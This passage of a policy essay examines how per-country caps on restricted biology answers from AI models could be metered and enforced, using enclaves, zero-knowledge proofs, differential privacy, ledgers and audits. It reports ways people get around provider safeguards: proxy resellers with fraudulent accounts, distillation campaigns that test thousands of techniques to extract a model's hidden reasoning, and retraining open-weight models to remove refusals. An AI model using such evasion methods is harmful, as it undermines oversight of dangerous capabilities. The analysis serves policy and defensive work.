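5. The user computes the same hashes from the published code and the conversation, and compares them with the signed ones.

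Jin and colleagues changed the filter's code, the signed document and the answer in 210 simulated attacks, and the check detected every one. The enclave increased the delay by 34% on average. The server cost 18.5 times as much as a basic one, though that was only 19 cents an hour.

To work as a meter, the program would also add up the restricted answers and sign a statement at the end of the quarter that the total was below 2,000. It would need protection against a provider restarting the enclave from an old copy to lower the count. The program counts only the answers that pass through it, so the verifier would still need a network tap to find answers that bypassed it.

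The filter in this system has to be public, so a dishonest developer can study it for weaknesses. A provider could instead let the verifier's experts test its classifier in a secure room, then load it as a secret input and publish only a hash. But the classifier would then have to run inside protected hardware too. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, the enclave called an outside service to run the filter, so the signed document proved that the program had made the call but not that the service had run the right model.

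The experiment also relied on Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. Amazon resells other companies' models, so it might have an interest in a low total under a regional cap. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects more broadly that attestation moves trust to the chip maker's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through timing or power use, for example. Attestation also ties a provider to particular chips and excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. OpenAI has a team working on such systems, and one of its engineers, Tetali, lists trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges in *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Any change to the program changes its measurement, so the verifier would have to approve each new version.

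Even a perfect enclave proves only that the filter ran. Llama Guard 3, one of the filters Jin and colleagues tested, caught just 54% of unsafe content. If a provider used it to count restricted answers, the enclave would sign a total that was far too low.

### Adding up numbers that nobody can see

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust an auditor or a chip maker. Research on electricity bills uses the same basic idea. A smart meter that reports every half-hour reveals when a household sleeps, cooks and goes on holiday, but the supplier needs only the amount due. Around 2010, cryptographers worked out how to calculate the bill without revealing the readings.

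Suppose a household uses 2, 1 and 3 units of electricity in three periods, at 10, 10 and 30 cents a unit, so the bill is 120 cents. The meter signs a commitment to each reading, the customer's device calculates the bill, and the supplier checks the bill against the commitments. This requires commitments that the supplier can add up without opening them, which isn't possible with ordinary hashes.

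A toy version shows how a provider could use the same method. For each answer, let $x$ be 1 if it is restricted and counts against $J$, and 0 otherwise. The provider picks a secret random number $r$, calculates $2^x \times 3^r$, divides the result by 23 and publishes the remainder.

| Answer | Label $x$ (secret) | Random number $r$ (secret) | $2^x \times 3^r$ | Published remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
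| A | 1 | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 243 | 13 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 54 | 8 |

The verifier multiplies the published numbers to get $18 \times 13 \times 8 = 1{,}872$, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. The provider then reveals only that the labels add to 2 and the random numbers to 10. The verifier calculates $2^2 \times 3^{10} = 236{,}196$, which also leaves 9, so the total matches. The verifier still doesn't know which two answers were restricted. Real systems replace 23 with a number hundreds of digits long, or use an equivalent method, so that nobody can find a false total that fits.

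The provider can also hide the total and prove only that it is within the cap. To do this, it commits to each binary digit of the unused allowance and proves that every digit is 0 or 1, which is impossible if the unused allowance is negative. For a cap of 2,000, 11 digits are enough. The provider must also prove that each label is 0 or 1, since otherwise it could enter −500 for one answer and cancel 500 others.

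All this takes little computing time. Even if each record took a millisecond, 200 million records would take about 56 hours on one processor core. The mathematics is well established, although no AI provider uses it to report restricted answers.

Road tolls are a closer precedent because the driver, like the provider, can underreport use. In one kind of scheme, a unit in the car commits to the charge for each stretch of road and reveals only the monthly total. A driver could switch the unit off, so roadside cameras photograph some of the cars. The driver of a photographed car has to open the commitment for that place and time and show the correct charge. With cameras on a random 5% of stretches, a driver who hides ten stretches has a 40% chance of getting caught. The network tap provides the same kind of check on an AI provider.

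But electricity meters and toll units measure physical quantities. An engineer can check a household's meter by fitting a second one beside it, and the two should agree. The label on an AI answer is a judgement, and two good classifiers may disagree about it. The toy calculation would still work if the provider had labelled every dangerous answer 0.

The provider also has to add up only the labels that remain after human reviewers discard the classifier's false alarms, which make up nearly all of its flags. Cryptography can show that a reviewer signed a label, but not that the reviewer judged the answer correctly.

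### Proving that the classifier ran

A provider could at least prove that each flag came from the agreed classifier. This is much harder than adding up labels, because the provider has to express the classifier's calculation, which involves billions of multiplications, as equations and prove that they all hold.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports one of the fastest systems. It takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip to prove that a 32-billion-parameter model processed 4,096 tokens, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that, unlike Sable, hides the weights. It handles about 111 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip. According to Song, proving with FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to read the same text.

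Older and smaller systems suggest how fast the field has moved. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a measured time of 388 seconds for zkLLM, a 2024 system, to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) takes 14 seconds on a laptop, but for a model with only 250,000 parameters.

| System | Model | What it proved | Time |
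|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | One run | 388 s |
| Jolt Atlas | 250,000 parameters | One run | 14 s |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s |
| FlashProve | 401 billion parameters, 16 billion used per token | 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | About 9 s each |

Solberg estimates a proving cost of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. If a classifier that large read all 200 billion tokens of $J$'s answers, proving its work would cost about $3.1 million, more than the $2 million that customers paid in the earlier billing example. Proving it with FlashProve would keep about 240 H100 chips busy for the whole quarter. If the cost fell in proportion to classifier size, proving the work of a one-billion-parameter classifier would cost about $100,000 a quarter.

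The provider could also prove only a random sample of labels, which the verifier chooses after the provider has committed to all of them. By the rule of three, if 300,000 proofs were all correct, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 2,000 of all the labels differed from the classifier's output. At FlashProve's speed, those proofs would take about 770 chip-hours, less than one chip running for the quarter. Sampling makes it practical to check even a large classifier, provided the records are complete.

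Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that it would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits only classifiers that the provider is willing to publish. Each FlashProve commitment to the weights can serve at most 688,127 batches, which is plenty for a sample, but proving every answer in $J$ would use up about 12 commitments a quarter.

Both systems also use an integer version of the model for their proofs, to avoid rounding differences between runs. Solberg's integer version chose the same most likely token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. This is a serious drawback for proving what a chatbot wrote, but it matters less for a meter, because the parties can agree that the integer version is the official counting classifier and measure its errors directly.

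Song's system avoids the integer version by checking random parts of the ordinary calculation after the user has received the answer. It is meant to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half the calculation and still pass. Lowering the tolerance to 10% would increase the spot checks needed for each proof from 315 to 2,073. But a provider could cheat a meter just by changing a 1 to a 0, without saving any computing power, and Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output from the guarantee.

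The lighter method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a calculation in about 6 milliseconds and then reveals random parts of it. Those parts include some of the model's weights, so the method doesn't suit a classifier whose weights must stay secret. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still describes even the practical proof systems as early-stage infrastructure, not a drop-in replacement for ordinary high-volume services.

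### Splitting the calculation between several parties

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. It would be useful if a cap applied to a country's total use across all providers, because providers would not want to tell their competitors how much they sell there.

Suppose three providers delivered 700, 900 and 300 restricted answers to $J$. Each provider splits its figure into three random-looking shares that add up to the figure when only the last four digits of the sum are kept, and sends one share to each of three servers. The verifier, an industry body and a university might run one server each.

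| Provider | Secret total | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 | Share for server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 4,100 | 9,350 | 7,250 |
| B | 900 | 2,600 | 5,800 | 2,500 |
| C | 300 | 8,000 | 1,400 | 900 |
| Last four digits of the sum | 1,900 | 4,700 | 6,550 | 650 |

Each server publishes only its sum. The three sums add up to 11,900, and the last four digits give the national total of 1,900. No server learns any provider's figure unless all three servers pool their shares. The arithmetic is simple, and employers in Boston have already used the method to measure the gender pay gap without revealing their payrolls. The method doesn't stop a provider from entering a false figure, so each provider would still have to prove its own total.

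The parties could in principle also use joint computation to run the classifier, without the verifier revealing its classifier or the provider revealing the conversations. A related technique, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer work on encrypted text without decrypting it. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that both techniques add significant overhead to running a language model, and that for joint computation much of it comes from the messages the parties exchange. Joint computation is therefore ready for adding up a few totals, but not for classifying billions of answers.

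### Publishing a total without exposing a person

A published total can reveal one person's data even if nobody sees the records behind it. Someone who knows about every restricted answer in $J$ except one researcher's can subtract to find that researcher's total. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the published figure. The strength of the protection depends on a number called epsilon ($\varepsilon$). Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is about 2.7 when $\varepsilon$ is 1. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection but requires more noise.

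The amount of noise also depends on how much one person can change the total. If a user can add at most 50 answers and $\varepsilon$ is 1, the standard method draws noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale $b$ of $50/1 = 50$. The chance that the noise exceeds some value $t$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-t/b}.$$

Setting this to 5% gives $t = b\ln 10 \approx 2.3b$, or about 115. The noise is symmetric, so it also has a 5% chance of lowering the published figure by more than 115. To show with 95% confidence that the true count is at most 2,000, the provider has to publish a figure of 1,885 or less.

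| Most one user can add | $\varepsilon$ | Noise scale | 95% margin | Highest passing figure, cap of 2,000 | Highest passing figure, cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 115 | 1,885 | Below zero |
| 50 | 0.5 | 100 | 230 | 1,770 | Below zero |
| 50 | 0.1 | 500 | 1,151 | 849 | Below zero |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 23 | 1,977 | 77 |

A margin of 115 is tolerable for a cap of 2,000 but too large for a cap of 100, where even a provider that delivered nothing would usually fail. The noise also adds to the other uncertainties in the upper bound, so the parties would have to divide the 5% risk of error between the noise and those other uncertainties.

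The limit of 50 answers per user could hide heavy use if the provider enforces it as statisticians often do, by ignoring whatever a person contributes beyond the limit. If a weapons developer received 900 restricted answers, the meter would count only 50. The provider should instead stop delivering restricted answers to a user who reaches 50. That is another reason to set a limit per user as well as per country, although someone with several accounts could still exceed it.

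A provider that chose the noise alone could deliver 2,100 answers and keep drawing until it got −300, which would let it report 1,800. The provider and the verifier should therefore each contribute random values, as they would for the network tap. Protection also weakens with each figure reported. After four quarterly figures with $\varepsilon = 1$, the factor for someone who used the service all year could be as high as $e^4$, or about 55.

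### When one laboratory is the whole country

Noise that is large enough to hide one person's use may be too small to hide an institution's. Suppose a small country has only one laboratory that works with dangerous pathogens, and the country's published total rises from about 40 to about 900. Readers could guess that the laboratory has started a new project. If the laboratory has 20 researchers, the factor that protects them as a group is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, which is too large to give any protection. Hiding a laboratory that might receive 1,000 answers would require a noise scale of 1,000 and a margin of about 2,300, which is more than the cap.

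It would be better not to publish a figure for small countries. The provider could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show only that the exact total was within the cap, which needs no noise and reveals one yes or no per quarter. The verifier could no longer see a gradual rise, and a failed proof would still point to the laboratory. But if the proof succeeded, a rival state would learn only that the country had stayed within its cap.

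AI companies already publish some figures by country. Since 2025 Anthropic has released studies of how people in different countries use Claude and for which tasks, and OpenAI has studied ChatGPT use similarly. In these studies an AI model labels a sample of conversations, and researchers see totals instead of the text. The researchers usually leave out very small groups so that nobody can identify individuals.

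These studies show that a provider can attribute and classify use on a large scale without employees reading it all. But they can't replace a meter, because restricted answers are so rare. A random sample of a million answers from the invented provider's worldwide traffic would include about 38,000 from $J$. If $J$ were exactly at its cap, the expected number of restricted answers among them would be 0.4. If the sample did include one or two, the rule against very small groups would remove them.

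### Customers whose conversations nobody keeps

All these checks need stored prompts or answers, but some customers pay for a zero-retention contract, under which the provider keeps neither. If these customers make up just 1% of $J$'s traffic, the auditor can't sample any of their 2 million answers, a number 1,000 times the cap.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both trying to detect misuse over many sessions without holding these customers' data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that, with the customer-held storage described earlier, a customer such as a bank can hold the encryption keys and set the access rules. Automated checks cover a rolling window of the bank's data and send any flags, including signs of attempts to develop biological weapons, directly to the bank. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, and each of its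 main features is optional.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system called Private Safety Processing. The content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI receives an alert with the risk's category and severity, but not the conversation. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share more.

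OpenAI's version is a better starting point for a meter because the provider could add up the alerts. But an alert may concern a pattern across many messages, so the number of alerts is not the number of restricted answers. Neither system lets an auditor look for answers the classifier missed.

The provider could fix this by keeping a hash of every answer while the customer keeps the text. If the auditor drew one of those answers, the customer would have to produce the text that matched the hash. Missing text should count as restricted, because otherwise a weapons laboratory could delete its records. Ordinary customers would then have to store their data carefully, since even one lost answer would count as restricted use in an otherwise clean sample of 300,000. Alternatively, a second model inside an enclave could review a random sample of answers as the provider delivered them, add the result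 to the count and delete the text. That would preserve zero retention, but nobody could check the second model's decisions later.

### What data-protection law allows

European law would restrict a meter even if the technology worked. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for processing personal data. Complying with a legal obligation is one such basis, but only if the obligation comes from EU or member state law. A provider that scanned European users' messages to comply with a US cap would need a different basis, and sending samples to a verifier abroad would raise further questions. The regulation also requires companies to collect no more data than they need and gives extra protection to health data, which often appears in conversations about biology.

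Keeping everyone's records in case an auditor asks for them is risky too. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a law that made telephone and internet companies store, for between six months and two years, data on who had contacted whom. One of the court's main objections was that the law covered practically everyone, including people with no link to serious crime. A quarterly meter would keep records for a shorter time, but those records would include what people wrote.

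The law makes exceptions for very serious harms. US companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material they find, although they don't have to search for it. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible abuse material for manual review, even for customers with zero retention. A legislature could create a similar exception for CBRN weapons. But companies can often recognise abuse images by comparing them with a database of known ones, while a classifier for restricted assistance has to interpret new text and will flag many innocent scientists.

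Ansari observes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs, and that the law in this area is less developed than the technology. A statute creating a regional cap would therefore need to specify who may read a sampled answer, how long the provider must keep it, and whether the police may use what an auditor finds.

### The surveillance objection

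Critics could argue that a meter is a surveillance system whatever its purpose. It labels every user by country and every answer by subject, and a government decides which subjects matter. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes safety monitoring and potential government visibility as "now adjacent concepts". A government that built the meter to count answers about pathogens could later add encryption, protests or abortion. Scientists might also stop asking legitimate questions if they thought a foreign state was counting them.

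A defender of the meter would be partly right to reply that large providers already scan messages for misuse, so a cap would add little except a total. But providers can now choose what to look for and refuse a government's request, and a legal duty to meter would take away some of that freedom.

Another reply is that the verifier would see only a number, or even just a yes or no. That addresses the fear that officials will read people's messages, and it is a good reason to prefer cryptographic proofs and enclaves to handing over logs. But the list of subjects could still grow. A zero-knowledge proof works equally well for any list, and could hide a change of list from the public as effectively as it hides the conversations.

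Defenders can also point out that users may be worse off without the meter. When Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in June 2026, it shut off two models for everyone. A government that can't count restricted answers may decide to block a whole country, including its vaccine researchers. This argument is strong if the government would otherwise impose a ban, but it does not protect the public from later misuse of the meter.

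The best protection against a growing list is to make changes public, which conflicts with the reasons for keeping parts of it secret. One compromise is to publish the subject headings and the hash of the classifier, and keep only the detailed definitions and test questions confidential. Any change to the classifier would change its hash, so the government could not alter it unnoticed. A court or a panel of states could have the power to reject new versions. Petrie and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for their chip enclosures, with a quorum of states controlling the rules. If $J$ had a seat on such a panel, its government could object to political additions, but it would also see the confidential definitions that its own weapons laboratories might want to evade.

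## Acting on the count, and supply the count misses

A provider needs a running count for each capped country and a plan for what to do as the count approaches the limit. An audit at the end of the quarter can show whether the provider stayed under its cap, but it comes too late to prevent an overrun.

### A counter that stops early enough

The counter for $J$ must stop before 2,000, because the upper bound also has to cover restricted answers that the classifier missed and requests placed in the wrong country. If the provider sets aside 500 answers for misses and 300 for misplaced requests, it can knowingly deliver 1,200 restricted answers in the quarter.

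Classifier flags are too unreliable to update the counter directly. At the false-alarm rate in the earlier example, harmless requests from $J$ would cause about 1,100 flags a day and use up the 1,200 in little more than a day. The provider could avoid this by blocking every flagged request from the public, so those requests would add nothing to the counter. Approved users, such as vaccine laboratories, could receive restricted answers, and they would send few enough requests for the provider to use a slower, more accurate check.

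When an approved user's request looks restricted, the system could deduct one unit from the counter before the model answers. It would return the unit if the answer never reached the user, or if the slower check found that the answer was not restricted. If the system deducted the unit only after delivery, several simultaneous requests could be answered when only one unit remained.

An early warning at 80% of the allowance, or 960 answers, would give laboratories time to postpone less urgent work and the government of $J$ time to request a supplementary allowance, as governments do under the 1961 drug convention. The provider should also track how quickly the allowance is used. If half is gone in the first fortnight, the provider should find out why before the count reaches 960.

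Without reserved shares, one busy laboratory could use up all the answers. The provider could divide 900 answers among named laboratories and keep 300 for emergencies such as an outbreak.

Once the allowance is used up, the provider can refuse further requests or pass them to a weaker model, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes for many flagged biology queries. The provider would have to block any restricted answers from the weaker model, but the fallback would still help a laboratory whose question fell just outside the restriction.

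### Fifty answers left and four data centres

A large provider runs the same model in several data centres. Suppose four of them serve $J$ and exchange their counts once an hour. At noon the shared count is 1,150, so each data centre records 50 answers remaining. The table shows the next hour under two systems. In the first, each data centre stops only when its own deliveries since noon reach 50. In the second, the provider has divided the 50 among the data centres in advance as fixed quotas.

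| Data centre | Restricted requests | Delivered with hourly counts | Quota | Delivered with quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 45 | 13 | 13 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 13 | 13 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| Total | 90 | 90 | 50 | 41 |

With hourly counts, the total reaches 1,240, which is 40 over the limit, even though every data centre followed its instructions. In the worst case, all four would each deliver 50 answers, and the provider would exceed the limit by 150. In general, when the count shows $R$ answers remaining, $n$ data centres can together exceed the limit by up to $(n-1)R$.

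Quotas make an overshoot impossible, even if the data centres lose contact with each other. But A and B turn away 49 requests between them while C and D have nine unused answers. The provider can reduce this waste by handing out answers in small batches and moving unused ones to busier data centres.

A single provider may not need quotas. An allowance of 1,200 answers a quarter is only about 13 a day, so every data centre could check one central counter before each answer. Quotas are more useful when there is no live connection, as with a reseller that reports once a day.

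### Blocking now or penalising later

A regulator could require the provider to block answers as the allowance runs out, or let the provider manage its own supply and penalise it if an audit finds it supplied too much. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) combines the two approaches for individual users. Real-time safeguards can block or limit an answer, and Anthropic may later warn users it suspects of a violation, or throttle, limit, suspend or end their access.

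| | Blocking before delivery | Penalty after an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds, before the user has the answer | Weeks or months, when the user has already had time to act on it |
| Typical error | An honest scientist loses access | Restricted answers go out before anyone notices |
| Appeals | Useful only if fast | Can take weeks and use all the evidence |
| Identity data | Evidence of country before the answer goes out | Records that link answers to accounts, kept until the case ends |

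Fast appeals look feasible, since reviewers would have about 11 cases a day if users contested 1% of the 100,000 false alarms in a quarter. Confidentiality is the harder problem, because a reviewer may need to know what a scientist is working on, and the scientist may not want to explain an unpublished project to the provider.

Real-time blocking by country requires identity data from more people than auditing does. To decide whether an answer would use up $J$'s allowance, the provider has to establish each user's country before answering, including for users who turn out to live elsewhere. If the law penalises only the provider, auditors can instead work out countries for a sample of answers, but penalising a user requires identifying them.

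Anthropic takes a middle course in enforcing its regional restrictions. It can require identity verification when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reported in June 2026 that the company may store a scan of an identity document, a photo or video, and a template of the user's facial geometry. The policy did not apply to business customers, including those using the API, so Anthropic would have to rely on those companies to identify their own staff.

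I would block answers that are clearly restricted, since a late penalty can't take an answer back. I would use audits for everything else, and to find restricted answers that the blocking missed.

### Who gets approved access

Reserved shares are useful only if laboratories can become approved users. AI companies have begun to set up approval programmes for biology, though mostly for institutions in or near their home countries.

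In August 2026, Anthropic said in *Expanding support for scientists* that it was setting up an access programme with the US government for professional biologists, whose work the Fable models block. It announced the programme in September, along with Fable 5.1, as the Life Sciences Verification Program. Participants use Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with safeguards adapted to professional research and development. All its other safeguards stay on. R&D World described the programme as invitation-only. It was then open only to US organisations, though Anthropic was working with the government to admit more domestic and international partners.

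By late November, life scientists could apply for access to the newer Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* limits access to vetted organisations but does not list eligible countries.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* similarly offers a less restricted service to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things, before granting access.

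Cybersecurity programmes have gone further. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing, which gives organisations access to Mythos to secure important software, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access, so that a security team can apply for the one that suits its work. Biology could use the same structure. A lower level might cover general laboratory methods, and a higher one work on listed pathogens by institutions with suitable containment.

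The September rules would have turned a positive cap for $J$ into a near-ban. A vaccine laboratory there could not have joined Anthropic's programme, however good its safety record, and the 1,200 answers would have gone unused. A government that sets a cap above zero therefore needs to say which foreign institutions may qualify and who decides. If the US government has to approve each one, it can deny $J$ its allowance without changing the cap.

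These biology programmes control who gets help and under which safeguards. Their announcements mention no limit on the amount of help, so a provider would have to add a counter.

### Ten providers, one country

The invented rule caps each provider separately. If ten providers each deliver 1,500 restricted answers to $J$, all of them comply and the country receives 15,000. A per-user limit has the same weakness, because someone allowed 50 answers from each provider can collect 500 from all ten. To limit the total, the government needs one cap and one ledger covering all the providers.

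A shared cap also reduces the sampling an audit needs if the providers cooperate. Suppose ten equal providers split $J$'s 200 million answers and a national cap of 2,000 restricted answers. If an auditor checks them separately, each has to show that it delivered fewer than 200 restricted answers out of 20 million. By the rule of three, that takes 300,000 sampled answers per provider with none restricted, or 3 million altogether. A single random sample from all their traffic needs only 300,000. But the single sample can show only whether the group complied, so the auditor would have to look further if it found too many restricted answers.

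#### Who could keep the ledger

A regulator in the providers' home country could compel them to report, but providers elsewhere might refuse to share their figures with it. A treaty body would be more acceptable to several governments, though they would have to give it access to company data. The International Narcotics Control Board is a working model for such a body. An industry association could start sooner but would have little power over a member that cheated.

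Cloud companies are another candidate. Ansari summarises Heim and colleagues' argument that companies renting out computing power could serve as record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers. These companies already process much of the traffic. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to competing AI models, so an AI provider might not want them to see its sales.

#### What competitors would learn

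A ledger that displayed the remaining allowance would give providers information about their rivals' business. Suppose only two providers serve $J$ and the ledger shows that 700 of 2,000 answers remain. A provider that has delivered 400 can work out that its rival has delivered 900. With ten providers, each would learn only the combined figure for the other nine, but a sudden jump in that figure might still reveal that a rival had won a large research customer.

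The ledger's keeper could instead hide the total and hand out answers in batches of 20. A provider that ran out would ask for another batch and receive a yes or a no. When the keeper first refused a provider, the other nine might each hold 20 unused answers, so up to 180 answers, or 9% of the cap, could go to waste. Batches of five would reduce the maximum waste to 45 answers but give the keeper a more detailed record of each provider's sales.

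With the secure joint computation described earlier, not even the keeper would see the figures. The servers would calculate only whether to grant the next batch. With batches of 20, they would do this about 100 times a quarter, which takes very little computing.

Every provider will know when the allowance runs out, because they will all start getting refusals. The parties would also have to agree on how to divide the early batches. A division based on past sales would favour established companies, while equal shares would leave many answers with providers with few scientific customers.

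### After a breach or an inconclusive result

If an audit finds that a provider exceeded its cap, the verifier's first job is to preserve the records and find out who received the excess. It makes a big difference whether 2,300 answers went to hundreds of students or mostly to one group. The verifier may then have good reason to look at identities it did not need to calculate the total, preferably with a court's permission.

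The right response also depends on the cause. If a software fault allowed simultaneous requests to claim the same unit, the provider should fix the counter and have an auditor test it. If the excess was small and accidental, the verifier could deduct the 300 extra answers from the next quarter's cap. Similarly, under the 1961 drug convention, a country's surplus at the end of one year reduces what it may make or import the next.

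Deliberate violations need penalties, but a fine based on revenue would be far too small. At the prices in the earlier billing example, 2,000 answers bring in $20. A provider is more likely to cheat to save the cost of complying than to earn that revenue. Suppose complying takes 55 reviewers at $20,000 each per quarter, or $1.1 million. If an audit catches half the providers that skip this work, the fine has to be over $2.2 million for skipping it to cost more, on average, than it saves.

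The verifier could also suspend the provider's service in $J$, which would stop its further supply there but punish laboratories that had done nothing wrong. It would be fairer to suspend only the provider's right to deliver restricted answers and to transfer the approved laboratories, with their remaining allowances, to another provider.

An inconclusive result doesn't justify a penalty for exceeding the cap, but it should have consequences. Otherwise a provider close to the limit might prefer to keep poor records. The verifier could take a larger sample and require the provider to set aside more of its next allowance to cover what the count misses. After two inconclusive quarters in a row, the agreement could require an on-site auditor or a network tap.

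A verifier abroad has less leverage. It can't fine a foreign company that has no business in its territory, and the company's own government may protect it. The verifier's government could close its market to the company, restrict chip exports, publish the evidence or suspend its own treaty obligations. Each of these responses could damage the agreement more than a few hundred excess answers would, so the parties should decide in advance which violations are serious enough to justify them.

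### When a reseller hides the user

All these responses assume that answers pass through the meter and count against the right country. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a large trade that makes the second assumption false. Proxy services, also called "transfer stations", open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, then sell access to people in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve.

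Some users don't know they are using such a service. Anthropic found that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. A meter based on account details would have counted those answers under the wrong countries.

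Volume limits would not have caught this, because 300,000 requests spread evenly come to fewer than six per account per day, which looks like ordinary use of a chatbot at work.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did something similar with selected users of coding tools. One of them was working with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry. DeepSeek secretly passed that user's request to Anthropic, an American company. Asking the user for a location would not have helped Anthropic, because the user did not know Anthropic was involved.

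The report also describes resellers that save and sell their customers' conversations. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts through data vendors. An answer the provider counted once may therefore reach many more readers.

### Copying a model through its answers

Those transcripts are valuable because a company can use them to train its own model. In distillation, a developer trains a second model to imitate a strong model's answers to many requests. Companies often do this legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic calls covert, large-scale copying without permission "illicit distillation."

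Between February and September 2026, Anthropic detected distillation campaigns that it attributed to seven Chinese companies. It published exchange counts for five of them, where an exchange is a request and its answer.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
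| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The total is about 190 million, close to the 200 million requests that the invented country $J$ sends in a quarter. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. Automated programming work can produce that many requests, so even the largest campaign would be hard to stop with a per-account limit.

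The campaigns mostly targeted programming, software tool use and logical reasoning, not biology. Several included attempts to recover the model's full reasoning, which Anthropic normally withholds. One company tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then used the successful techniques on a larger scale.

A per-answer cap does little to limit this kind of copying. Anthropic's research found that a distilled model can help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology even if it was trained on exchanges that contained little about biology. Nearly all 151 million of Alibaba's exchanges could therefore have been harmless by the rule's definition and added nothing to the restricted total. Anyone who held the finished copy could then produce as many restricted answers as they liked, without Claude's safeguards and without Anthropic's meter counting them.

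Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting its competitors' copying as dangerous, and its report does not say how much ability in biology a copy gains. A distilled model may be much weaker than the original, and its developer can add new safeguards. But a regional cap would be pointless if users could query a copy without limit, even one only half as useful as the original.

The rule would need a separate provision for bulk extraction, based on how an organisation uses the answers. Providers can also make copying harder. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the model's reasoning, a common way to extract that reasoning. Anthropic also tries to link proxy accounts to the organisation behind them, because banning accounts one at a time achieves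 little. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

### Models that anyone can run

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so nobody has to copy the model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish the parameters, and that export controls can still work only if they target the right chokepoints.

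A government can require tests before an open-weight model is published. It can also act through hosting, since many customers use these models through a cloud company, which can meter them like any other provider. But someone who downloads the model and runs it on their own machines leaves no usage record with anyone else. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Ansari notes that this defeats safeguards built into the model, although controls on an outside platform can survive.

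#### How far behind are they in biology?

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones in general ability, but there is no agreed figure for the gap in biology. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on Anthropic's protein-design test, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic published no score for an open-weight model. Protein design is also a poor guide to whether a model can help a novice whose experiment has failed.

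It would be more useful to measure how long open-weight models take to reach an agreed level of danger. According to R&D World, Anthropic rates Fable 5.1 as having "CB-1" capabilities, meaning it could help someone with a basic technical background produce biological or chemical weapons. If evaluators ran the same tests on every major open-weight release, regulators could count the months between the first closed model to reach that level and the first open one.

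The practical gap between Fable 5.2 and an open-weight model without refusals is smaller than the difference in their abilities. A member of the public who asks Fable 5.2 a flagged biology question gets an answer from a weaker model or no answer, so the open-weight model is more useful to them if it can do better than that.

### Does a cap only move demand elsewhere?

A cap may achieve little if comparable help is available elsewhere. Michael Aaron Cody makes this argument about the June 2026 export controls in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*. He concludes that the order did little for national security and gave OpenAI an advantage, because GPT-5.5 remained available while Anthropic's models were offline.

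Cody sees the order as the latest in a series of failures. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition, then moved most commercial encryption to ordinary export controls in 1996 because it could not stop published mathematics from spreading. In 2013, 41 countries agreed to control software used for hacking. The definitions also covered legitimate security testing, and the US Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule after researchers and companies objected.

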